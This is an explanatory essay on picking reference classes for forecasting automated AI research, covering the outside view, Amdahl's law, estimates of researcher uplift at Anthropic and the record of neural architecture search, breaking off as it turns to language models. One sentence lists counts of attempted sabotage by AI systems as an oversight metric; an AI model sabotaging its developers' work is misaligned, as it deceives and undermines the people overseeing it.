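# Choosing a reference class for forecasts of automated AI research

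## What a reference class is, and why automated AI research has no obvious one

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems, such as designing experiments, writing the code for them and interpreting the results. AI companies already give part of this work to their own models. Forecasters disagree about how much more the models will take over, and about how much faster AI will improve if they do. A common way to approach such questions is to look at how earlier attempts to automate technical work turned out, but the forecaster then has to decide which attempts are relevant.

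In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed workshop on automated AI research for AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. The workshop's report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), contrasts two views of the AI tools that researchers now use. Some observers see the early stages of a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which in turn helps build still better AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the end point of such a loop in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Other observers see something far more mundane, comparable to programmers' move from machine code to modern programming languages. The workshop's participants also split. One group expected a fast climb to very high degrees of automation, and the other expected a slower climb that levels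 off early. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

The two comparisons draw on different kinds of evidence. The move to programming languages already happened, so a forecaster can study how it changed programmers' output. The case for expecting an AI feedback loop rests on an argument about how the process would work, because there is no list of completed loops to consult.

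### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to the one at hand and whose outcomes are used to make a starting estimate. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. The outside view is a forecast based on the record of similar cases, and the inside view is a forecast based on how the case itself works.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls assembling a team in the 1970s to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of good progress, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, about other teams that had started from nothing. Fox said that about 40 percent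 of them had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team took eight more years to finish the book, and nobody ever used it.

The reference class here is teams that wrote a curriculum from scratch, and the base rate of failure is 40 percent. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate a few minutes earlier, but it had not occurred to him that it was relevant. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year figure a fluke and does not offer it as proof of the method. He claims only that a well-chosen class shows roughly where the answer lies and can reveal that the inside view is far off.

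The inside view reliably goes wrong on plans. Kahneman and Tversky explained in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that a project finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and although each possible mishap is unlikely, there are many of them. With twenty independent mishaps, each with a 5 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. People who picture the steps of a plan don't sense how high that chance is. Kahneman and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo added in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, so they never think to look up statistics on similar ones. The bias also affects small tasks. *Outside view*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, cites Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished, on average, one day before it.

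A forecaster who takes the outside view need not discard what is special about the case. Kahneman and Tversky recommended starting from the class average and moving towards one's impression of the case only as far as such impressions have proved reliable. In symbols:

forecast = class average + r × (impression − class average)

Here r is 0 if impressions have no relation to outcomes and 1 if they predict outcomes perfectly. Suppose novels of a certain type sell 5,000 copies on average, and an editor thinks a manuscript reads like a book that will sell 45,000. If r is 0.25, the forecast should be 15,000. Most people, including experts, forecast as if r were 1.

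### The reference class problem

In Kahneman's story the reference class was fairly obvious, which is unusual. Kahneman and Tversky noted that a publisher who wants to forecast a book's sales could look at other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or hardcover novels in general. These classes have different averages. The broadest class has the most data but includes books with little in common. The author's own books are the most natural comparison, but there may be so few of them that the new book falls outside their range.

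A single case belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and probability theory does not determine which frequency to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. For example, the probability of success may be 50 percent in class A and 10 percent in class B, and both figures can be correct. Together they still do not determine the probability for cases that belong to both classes. If the overlap is small, all or none of the cases in it may have succeeded.

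People who think of probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency still have to decide which record should move their belief. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher most closely associated with the reference class problem, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. That is sensible advice, but a class can be narrowed in more than one way. "Attempts to automate technical work" could be narrowed to "attempts to automate machine-learning work" or to "attempts that used general-purpose software", and a forecaster could defend either.

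*Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, a 2025 philosophy paper, argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million policies makes many predictions at once, but a forecast about whether AI will automate AI research concerns one event, and there is no run of similar forecasts that would expose a bad choice of class.

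Some problems may have no usable reference class. Kahneman and Tversky gave the examples of the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia, where they thought an expert could rely only on the details of the case. Lovallo is more optimistic. In McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*, he says he has never met a problem for which he could not find a class if he abstracted a little. His example is EMI, the music company that brought the CT scanner to market in the 1970s and lost money on it. He argues that EMI would have seen its odds were poor if it had looked at other newcomers to the medical-device business.

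This is less persuasive than it sounds, because Lovallo chose that class knowing what had happened to EMI. An optimist at EMI could have chosen companies that were the only sellers of a revolutionary product. Lovallo is right that forecasters can always find a reference class, but the problem is that they can find several.

### Four candidate precedents

Comparable cases are easier to find for automated AI research than for the leukemia example, because people have been trying to automate technical work for as long as there have been computers. Four of these efforts are similar enough to automated AI research for a forecaster to consider.

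- Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that chooses models, settings or architectures by search; the part of it called architecture search looks for the structure of a neural network. Its subject matter is the closest of the four, since it automates a piece of machine-learning work itself.
- Automatic programming means producing a program by machine from a higher-level statement of what the program should do. Its most familiar product is the compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions, and this is the precedent that CSET's more relaxed observers had in mind.
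- Electronic design automation, or EDA, is software that turns a description of a chip into a checked, manufacturable layout. It contains a feedback loop of its own, because the software runs on computers built from the chips that it helps engineers to design.
- Automated theorem proving is the finding or checking of mathematical proofs by machine. It is the most purely intellectual of the four, and a computer can verify a fully formal proof with near certainty, which is seldom true of a research idea in AI.

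Each candidate reference class resembles automated AI research in a different respect. AutoML has the same subject matter. Electronic design automation (EDA) has a similar feedback loop, because its tools help design the chips they run on. Theorem proving also depends on hard thinking, and automatic programming covers much of a research engineer's daily work. A forecaster who cares most about subject matter will therefore start from a different historical record than one who cares most about feedback.

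There are also only four cases, so a base rate taken from them can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Even that requires agreement on what counts as success, which is harder to define here than it was for Kahneman's curriculum expert, who could count finished textbooks.

### How well forecasting by analogy works

Looking for past cases is only worthwhile if they improve forecasts. Some experimental evidence suggests that they do, at least in other fields. In the most detailed test, the forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight real conflicts (*Structured analogies for forecasting*, 2007). Their 2004 working paper of the same title describes the design in full.

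The conflicts included a hostile takeover bid, a nurses' pay dispute and two countries quarrelling over a dam. For each conflict, experts received a description of at most two pages, disguised where they might have recognised it, and a list of three to six possible outcomes. Some experts just picked an outcome. Others first listed as many similar situations as they could think of, rated each for similarity from 0 to 10, and marked which of the possible outcomes it matched. The researchers then always used the outcome of the highest-rated analogy as the forecast, even if the expert expected a different one.

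| How the forecast was made | Correct | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 28% | – |
| Experts' unaided judgment | 32% | 106 |
| Structured analogies, all | 46% | 97 |
| Expert recalled one analogy | 38% | 53 |
| Expert recalled two or more | 56% | 44 |
| Two or more, with direct experience of the closest | 60% | 23 |

Structured analogies did better in all eight conflicts except the nurses' dispute. In 22 cases, the experts listed their analogies and then made a forecast that contradicted them. Those forecasts were right 25 percent of the time, while the mechanical rule, applied to the same analogies, was right 45 percent.

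These results need some discounting because eight conflicts is a small sample and Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to methods at random. Experts who could think of no analogy went into the unaided group. Those who could recall two similar disputes may also have known more about disputes, although long experience in conflict management was not by itself associated with better forecasts. Even so, the gap between one analogy and several is directly relevant to AI forecasting. A forecaster who remembers AutoML, notes that it did not transform the field and stops there is relying on a single analogy, as the 38 percent group did.

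The evidence on whether to pool every available case is mixed. When Green and Armstrong combined all 210 analogies, in four different ways, accuracy fell to 39 or 40 percent, below what they got from each expert's closest analogy alone. But in the first test in *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012), on private-equity investments, a whole reference class of analogies did better than a few that were familiar to the decision maker. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes a similar experiment. Members of a private-equity group forecast the return on one of their investments from the bottom up, and their median estimate was about 50 percent. They then filled in a table of comparable investments and found that their estimate was more than double the return on the most similar ones. This shows how much the two methods can differ, but we would need the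 investment's eventual return to know which was more accurate.

The second test may reconcile the two findings. Lovallo and colleagues forecast film revenue using similarity-based forecasting, which keeps the whole class but gives more weight to the cases that most resemble the target. It beat standard regression models. In McKinsey's podcast, Lovallo says that people looked at a poster and a line or two of description, then rated how similar the film was to 40 others that matched it in genre, actors and story line. With these ratings added to the usual predictors, such as budget, the average error was 25 percent. Lovallo compares this with the 100 percent error that a studio head admitted to, but that figure was a remark in a meeting, and the studio head's own examples were films expected to make $100 million that made $50 million or $150 million, so they missed by half the forecast.

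Weighting cases by similarity looks better than relying on a favourite case or treating all cases as equal. But films are about the easiest subject for this method, because there are hundreds of finished cases and each has an outcome in dollars. The four precedents for automated AI research have no common unit, and nobody has tested whether people's judgments of similarity predict anything when the cases are whole fields of technology.

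### Reference class tennis

When the choice of class is open and the stakes are high, people choose the class that suits them. One side says that AI research tools are like compilers, and the other replies that they are like the arrival of a more intelligent species. This exchange of rival classes is known as reference class tennis, and critics of the outside view say it leaves the two sides still arguing over the details of the case.

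Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, had a debate with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 that depended on which reference class to use. According to Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Yudkowsky objected that people use "outside view!" to end conversations. Because the method is supposed to beat detailed reasoning, they can dismiss any detailed argument against a particular class. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, has complained that people apply the label too widely. They use it for trend extrapolation, deference to experts and a general distrust of strange-sounding claims, and so give all of these the good reputation of reference classes. Lovallo also regrets the name, which he and Kahneman introduced. In the podcast he says that they "really screwed up", because people take it to mean an outsider's opinion when it was supposed to mean statistics.

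Freitas-Groff compared several competing reference classes for the question of whether AI more capable than humans would cause human extinction by 2070. The classes included known extinction threats, earlier inventions, defective products and the effect of newly dominant species on other species. Depending on how one interprets and combines them, the starting estimate ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Freitas-Groff argues that the exercise is still informative despite this range, because some classes are more plausible than others and because it becomes clear which class a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate. Here, putting more weight on what humans did to other animals should make one more worried.

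That reply is a good one, because knowing what a disagreement depends on is very useful even when it doesn't end the disagreement. But it works only if forecasters are honest about which classes they list, and when there are few cases, leaving one out can change the estimate a lot. For some of the classes, Freitas-Groff used a standard correction for small samples, which amounts to estimating the chance of success as (k + ½) / (n + 1), where k is the number of successes among n cases. If a forecaster decides that one of the four precedents above transformed its field, the estimate is 1.5 / 5, or 30 percent. If the forecaster then drops that precedent as "not really comparable", the estimate falls by more than half, to 0.5 / 4, or 12.5 percent.

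The practical remedy is to list the candidates and the criteria before looking at the outcomes. In the podcast, Lovallo recommends that everyone at a company, including the most senior person, agree on the reference cases before anyone shows the answer, so that nobody can send the analyst back for better ones. Green and Armstrong tested a procedure with the same logic. It asked experts to list analogies before judging their similarity, and the experts could not adjust the rule that turned their ratings into a forecast.

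Stated criteria do not guarantee a sound result. Green and Armstrong later applied structured analogies to what they called the global warming alarm movement. They searched the literature, asked experts with different viewpoints to nominate analogies, and screened the nominations against stated criteria. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". One weakness is the word "alarm" in the description of the target. It already suggests that the fear was excessive, and a search for similar cases will find other alarms. Describing automated AI research as "AI hype" or an "intelligence explosion" would likewise bias a search for precedents, in opposite directions.

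Forecasters of AI research have also usually seen the precedents' outcomes already. Anyone who knows enough about AutoML to judge its relevance, for example, also knows roughly how it turned out. Because forecasters can't be blinded to the outcomes, they have to limit their own discretion by writing down which precedents are on the list, including some nominated by people who expect a different answer; which features would make a precedent apt, and why those features should affect the outcome; and how the results will be combined. A precedent that meets the criteria then stays on the list even when its record doesn't support the forecast they expected.

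The outcome to be forecast belongs at the top of that sheet, because its wording partly determines which cases are comparable. Kahneman and Tversky observed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but much easier to compare by percentage budget overrun. A compiler, a chip-layout program and a theorem prover have little in common technically, so a forecaster needs a quantity that can be measured for all three.

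## Stating the outcome before comparing precedents

Writers define the automation of AI research differently. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, count the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, whether or not progress gets faster. If AI did half of a company's research work but results still arrived at the old rate, only Chan and colleagues would call that automation.

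### Four outcomes under one name

Forecasts of automated AI research concern at least four outcomes. The share of tasks automated is the proportion of the work that machines do. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's output per hour. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve relative to a stated earlier period. Replacement is the arrival of AI that can do the whole job of the best human researchers. OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 is roughly this last outcome.

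All four can take very different values at one company at about the same time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. Yet in April the company said that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Humans still chose which problems to work on, so AI had not replaced them. Depending on the outcome chosen, one could have defended any answer from "mostly" to "no" on whether Anthropic had automated AI research that spring.

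The share of tasks is the easiest of these to report and the least useful to a forecaster. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* objects that nobody knows how to convert a share of code into a speed-up for engineers. AI could write most of the code while output barely rises. The share also depends on what one counts. For example, Anthropic's leaders have given a figure of 90 percent or more, but it includes scripts and experimental code.

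Labour uplift is closer to what forecasters care about, but it is also ambiguous. A tenfold uplift could mean that every researcher works ten times as fast, or that the company has ten times as many researchers. The faster researchers are worth more, because a larger team has to coordinate and many steps in research have to wait for earlier ones. Speed also differs from value, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked about the two separately in a survey of people who use AI tools at work (METR, 2026). At Anthropic, Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors in April 2026, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same. That is a very large uplift when measured by time saved, but nobody would have spent four years on those fixes, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's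 time.

Progress can also speed up a lot while humans are still needed. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly because its argument did not account for large acceleration before full automation.

The same distinctions apply to the precedents. A compiler automates 100 percent of its translation task, but programmers still have jobs. Whether compilers sped up software progress, and by how much, is a separate question that requires its own evidence.

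### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers have a formula for what happens when a tool accelerates only part of a job. They call it Amdahl's law. Suppose a project takes one unit of time, and a tool makes a fraction f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The untouched part still takes 1 − f. The accelerated part used to take f and now takes f/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

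speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If a researcher spends half of the working day coding and AI makes the coding ten times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Even instant coding would raise the figure only to 2. In general, if a tool covers a fraction f of the work, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1 / (1 − f). Doubling a researcher's output therefore requires a tool that covers at least half of the work, and a tenfold gain requires one that covers at least 90 percent.

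AutoML was meant to automate tuning a model's settings and choosing its architecture. Suppose these tasks take up a tenth of a team's time, and a tool reduces that time to zero. The speed-up is 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. The tenth is only an illustration, but even if the true share were a fifth, the speed-up would be 1.25. At either share, AutoML's direct benefit would have been modest even if it had worked perfectly.

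This makes a small payoff from AutoML hard to interpret. It could mean that automated search did the job badly, or that it did a small job well. Only bad performance would be much of a warning about language-model agents, which take on a far larger part of the work. (The word "direct" matters here. The formula counts saved time, and if a search finds an architecture that no human would have tried, the benefit is a better model and the forecaster has to count it separately.)

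The formula assumes that people keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions and that the tool creates no new ones. Neither assumption is likely to hold for long. When a task takes less time, people do more of it. For example, a researcher who can test an idea in an hour instead of a week will test ideas that weren't worth a week's work. If the extra work is useful, the formula gives too low an answer.

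New tasks, by contrast, reduce the speed-up. Anthropic reports that its staff now produce so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. In the coding example, if reviewing the extra code took a tenth of the original project time, the speed-up would fall from 1.8 to 1 / (0.5 + 0.05 + 0.1), or about 1.5.

It is also easy to put the wrong number into the formula. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate that seven of its technical staff saved time by a factor of between 1.5 and 13 on tasks they did with Claude's coding tool. That range estimates s for tasks that people chose to give to an AI. Quoting it as the overall speed-up assumes that f is 1.

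### Four models of how automation proceeds

Amdahl's law describes a single moment, with f fixed, but the bigger disagreement is about what happens to f as AI improves. Toner and colleagues describe four models of this that lay behind the split at the CSET workshop.

In the explosion model, AI does a growing share of the research. It first raises productivity by perhaps 20 percent, and later multiplies it by 10, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks resist automation for a while, but faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them too. By Amdahl's law, AI would have to do at least 17, 90, 99 and 99.9 percent of the work to produce those gains, so the model depends heavily on automating the last few tasks.

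The fizzle model starts the same way, with AI doing more and more of the work. But the research yields too little per unit of compute and other inputs to keep the improvements compounding, so capabilities level off fairly early.

In the Amdahl's law model, AI takes over some tasks, such as writing code and running experiments, but can't do others, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres. Research can then go only as fast as humans do the remaining tasks.

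The expanding pie model drops the assumption that the list of tasks is fixed. Each time AI automates something, researchers find that further progress needs a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

| Model | Share of tasks automated | Pace of progress | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Approaches all | Keeps accelerating | Drop out |
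| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Levels off early | Do less and less |
| Amdahl's law | Stops partway | Manageable | Stay closely involved |
| Expanding pie | Rises, but new tasks appear | Possibly very fast | Stay central |

A forecast of only one measure can fail to settle the main disagreement. The share of tasks automated looks the same for years under explosion and fizzle, and the pace of progress can look the same under explosion and expanding pie. Those last two scenarios differ only in whether researchers keep having to take on new work that AI cannot do, which Toner and colleagues propose monitoring.

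The precedents are useful here because they have longer histories. A forecaster can check whether later tools took over the tasks that compilers or chip-design software left to engineers, whether those tasks held up everything else, or whether engineers moved on to new kinds of work. Sceptics of fast automation suspect that the tasks AI has taken over so far are unusually easy to specify and check. If so, quick progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

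### From lines of code to labour uplift

Forecasters often have data on one outcome and want to know about another. Thomas Kwa of METR works through an example in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026). He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

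Kwa treats research as the product of two ingredients, code and everything else, which includes thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. The simplest way for economists to combine two ingredients is the Cobb-Douglas function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half, roughly the median value that people he asks find reasonable, and assumes that AI helps only with coding. Eight times as much code then yields 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as much research.

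Amdahl's law gives only 1.8 for coding that is eight times faster. The answers differ because Cobb-Douglas allows researchers to get more out of the same amount of thought by writing more code. How far extra code can make up for a lack of other work is itself uncertain, so Kwa also uses a more general function with a parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 0, code and other work are like left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values they are like butter and margarine. If g is the speed-up per hour of coding, then

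uplift = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

With σ = 0, this becomes Amdahl's law, with β in place of f and g in place of s. If this case described Anthropic, its researchers could at most have doubled their code, however fast coding became, because they would have had no use for more. They increased it eightfold, so either the assumption of a fixed task mix fails at Anthropic or most of the extra code does little for research.

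For other values of σ, Kwa calculates how much faster coding must have become to produce eight times as much code, and the resulting uplift.

| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3.0 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

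The last column hardly changes. If extra code is of limited use, coding must have become enormously faster for researchers to write eight times as much code, and they have gained many free hours for other work. If extra code is very useful, researchers now code nearly all day, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount.

This stability is partly luck. Near σ = 1, the effect of σ on the logarithm of the uplift is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, where M is the growth in code. That expression is zero when M equals e², about 7.4, which is close to Anthropic's figure.

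The estimate is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa holds fixed but says a fuller analysis should vary. The cube root of 8 is 2, so the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls below 2 if researchers used to spend less than a third of their time coding.

The more serious doubts are about the code. AI may speed up routine code more than code where mistakes have serious consequences, and when Kwa allows for this, the uplift drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to write longer code than necessary. In a METR trial in early 2025, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa replies that code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level after AI was already writing most of it, so longer code can't explain most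 of the increase.

Some of the code also has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws a diagram of a project's dependencies and a complete rework of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, but they may code with AI because they enjoy it. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. The developers in METR's trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

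Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks these problems invalidate the argument. If the code is 1.5 times as long as necessary and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold, which the Cobb-Douglas formula converts to an uplift of only 1.6. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5, and he notes that AI probably helps with other work too. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the Cobb-Douglas figure would rise to 3.2.

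If β is one half and AI helps only with coding, the dispute depends on whether useful code per person has risen at least fourfold, since the square root of 4 is 2. We can't determine that by counting lines. Epoch AI, a research group, has tried a better method on the public code of OpenAI's Codex tool, using AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to reproduce each merged change unaided. By this measure, a small but growing fraction of contributors' days yield more than 24 hours of work. Wordy code doesn't inflate the estimates, but they still include changes that weren't worth making.

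### From labour uplift to the pace of progress

An uplift above 2 is compatible with Anthropic's statement that its overall progress had not nearly doubled, because research also needs compute for experiments. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = labour uplift^0.55 × compute growth^0.45

With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5.

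Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at a much higher requirement because she asks about capabilities, which depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter about equally in finding better algorithms, so the labour uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or between 4 and 9. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her guess for Anthropic in November 2026 is about 10.

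The exponents in both calculations are assumptions, so none of these figures is very reliable on its own. But "AI doubles progress" can require a labour uplift of 3.5 or of 10 depending on what is supposed to double, so the question is not definite until the forecaster specifies that.

### A form for the forecast question

Anthropic faced this problem in its own safety policy, which contains a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. In April 2026 it clarified the definition after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. As Cotra describes the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for the threshold to be met, the company must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.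 This definition provides nearly everything a forecast question needs except a date.

A question for AI research, and its counterpart for a precedent, could look like this:

| Field | Automated AI research | A precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Pace of improvement in AI capabilities at a leading company | Pace of improvement in what the field produces |
| Threshold | At least twice the baseline, for a full year | The same |
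| Date | By the end of 2028 | Within ten years of the tool's first practical use |
| Baseline period | Fastest sustained rate before AI did much of the research | Fastest sustained rate before the tool |
| Compute growth | Count only acceleration that extra compute does not explain | Count only gains that faster computers do not explain |

The doubling and the dates are examples, and a forecaster can change them as long as the change applies to every case. The baseline needs particular care. Anthropic's article measures the eightfold rise in code against 2021–2025 in one place and against 2024 in another, and these baselines are not equivalent because code per person was already climbing in 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses a third baseline, the preceding twelve months.

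How we treat compute can change the answer even more. Kwa considers a case in which compute grows eightfold over two years while labour uplift reaches 3.5. By Greenblatt's formula, research then runs about 5.1 times as fast, but AI labour accounts for only a factor of 2. Computers also became much faster over the decades when engineers developed compilers, chip-design software and theorem provers, so crediting all of a field's progress to its tools makes each precedent look better than it was.

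Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and recommend using several together, since none tracks automation perfectly. Lists of what AI systems may do without human approval help measure the share of tasks automated, and staff surveys help measure labour uplift. The yearly reduction in compute needed to reach a fixed score is one measure of the pace of progress. Experiments that compare AI working alone with humans and with mixed teams come closest to testing replacement. Other metrics, such as counts of attempted sabotage by AI systems, concern human oversight and matter less here.

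Some of these measures are unavailable for the past. Nobody can survey the programmers of 1957 about their productivity, but old records may still show how many people a project employed, how they divided their time, and how much it spent on machines rather than salaries. Headcount is the riskiest of these to interpret. Chan and colleagues treat a fall in the number of researchers as a sign of automation, but when a tool makes work cheaper, customers may want so much more of it that employment rises.

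Each precedent therefore needs a separate entry for each of the four outcomes, and some entries will stay blank. A report that software now lays out nearly all of a chip belongs under the share of tasks. If no record shows whether chips improved faster as a result, the entry for pace stays blank.

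## What AutoML and architecture search delivered

AutoML is the only one of the four precedents that automates part of machine-learning research itself, and its practitioners once expected a lot from it. Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, wrote that neural architecture search (NAS) promised to change the field as much as convolutional networks had when they set off the deep-learning boom in 2012. Instead, AutoML raised scores on some benchmarks and added a few small components to language models, but had little visible effect on the pace of AI progress. How far this should lower a forecast depends on why the effect was so small.

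### How the search loop works

In AutoML, people first fix a search space, the set of options that the system may try. A search method proposes an option, and an evaluator trains a model with it and returns a score. The search method uses the score to choose its next proposal, and the loop continues until the computing budget runs out.

The experiment that made architecture search famous followed this pattern. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le used software to design networks that classify the images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

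1. Zoph and Le chose the options. Their networks were stacks of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image to detect patterns. For each layer, the search could pick a filter height and a filter width from 1, 3, 5 and 7, and a number of filters from 24, 36, 48 and 64. It could also connect a layer directly to earlier ones.
2. A small neural network, the controller, wrote out a design as a string of such choices.
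3. The system built that design, trained it for 50 passes through 45,000 images and measured its accuracy on another 5,000.
4. The system then adjusted the controller, so that choices behind an above-average score became more likely and choices behind a below-average score became less likely.

The rule in the last step comes from reinforcement learning. If R is the score of a design, b is a running average of earlier scores, and P is the probability that the controller gave to the design, then

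change in controller ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P

A design that scores exactly the average therefore changes nothing.

With four options for each of three settings, a layer has 64 possible versions, and a 15-layer network has 64¹⁵, or about 10²⁷, even without counting the extra connections. Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors (GPUs). This took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) but 28 days according to the survey *AutoML* (2019), equivalent to 11,200 or 22,400 days on a single GPU.

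After some further tuning, the winning design misclassified 3.65 percent of the test images. A hand-designed network of a similar type had an error rate of 3.74 percent, but another hand-designed network in Zoph and Le's comparison had reached 3.46 percent. The search roughly matched the best human designers, but it used an enormous amount of compute. By 2018, a method named ENAS, in which candidate networks share trained weights, needed only about ten hours on one GPU.

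People still did much of the design. Zoph and Le chose the type of layer (convolutional), the activation function, and the score that would count as success. The controller could combine the components it was given in new ways but couldn't introduce others.

### Gains on benchmarks

Architecture search had its clearest successes in image recognition in 2019. For EfficientNet, Google researchers used a search to find a small network, then enlarged it with a scaling formula they had devised. The largest version matched the best accuracy on ImageNet, the field's main image benchmark, with about an eighth as many parameters as the previous leader. MobileNetV3, a Google network for phones, was about 3 percentage points more accurate than its predecessor and ran faster. Its search scored candidates partly on their speed on real phones, which is hard for a person to guess from a design. Engineers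 then reworked the slowest layers by hand. People did a substantial share of the design work on both networks, so only part of the improvement came from the search.

Other results from 2019 cast doubt on how much search methods in general contributed. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) picked candidates at random and stopped the unpromising ones early. They reached an error of 2.85 percent on CIFAR-10, against a published 2.89 percent for ENAS, although a newer method, DARTS, still did better. They also found that none of twelve recent architecture search papers had released enough material to reproduce their results exactly. Yang and colleagues tested eight search methods on five image datasets, comparing the networks each method found with random networks from the same search space. The searched networks did worse in 13 of the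 40 comparisons. On CIFAR-10, the best method gained 0.69 percentage points over random choice, while a better training recipe gained more than 3. When they trained 214 random networks from the DARTS search space, all had accuracies between 96.2 and 97.6 percent. People had designed the space so carefully that it contained hardly any bad networks, so a search could improve little on random choice.

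Search did much better than chance in wider spaces. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for a new optimizer, the rule that updates a network's weights during training. They searched programs built from 45 mathematical functions. The best of more than two million randomly sampled programs was still far worse than AdamW, the standard hand-designed optimizer. An evolutionary search, which makes random changes to good programs and keeps the improvements, started from AdamW and beat it on the small tasks used for scoring. The random-search results from narrow spaces therefore show that those spaces contain little to find, not that automated search is no better than luck.

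### What reached leading language models

A benchmark gain matters more if developers of leading models adopt the method that produced it. Three products of automated search had a serious chance of adoption because Google researchers intended them for Transformers, the type of network used in nearly all large language models.

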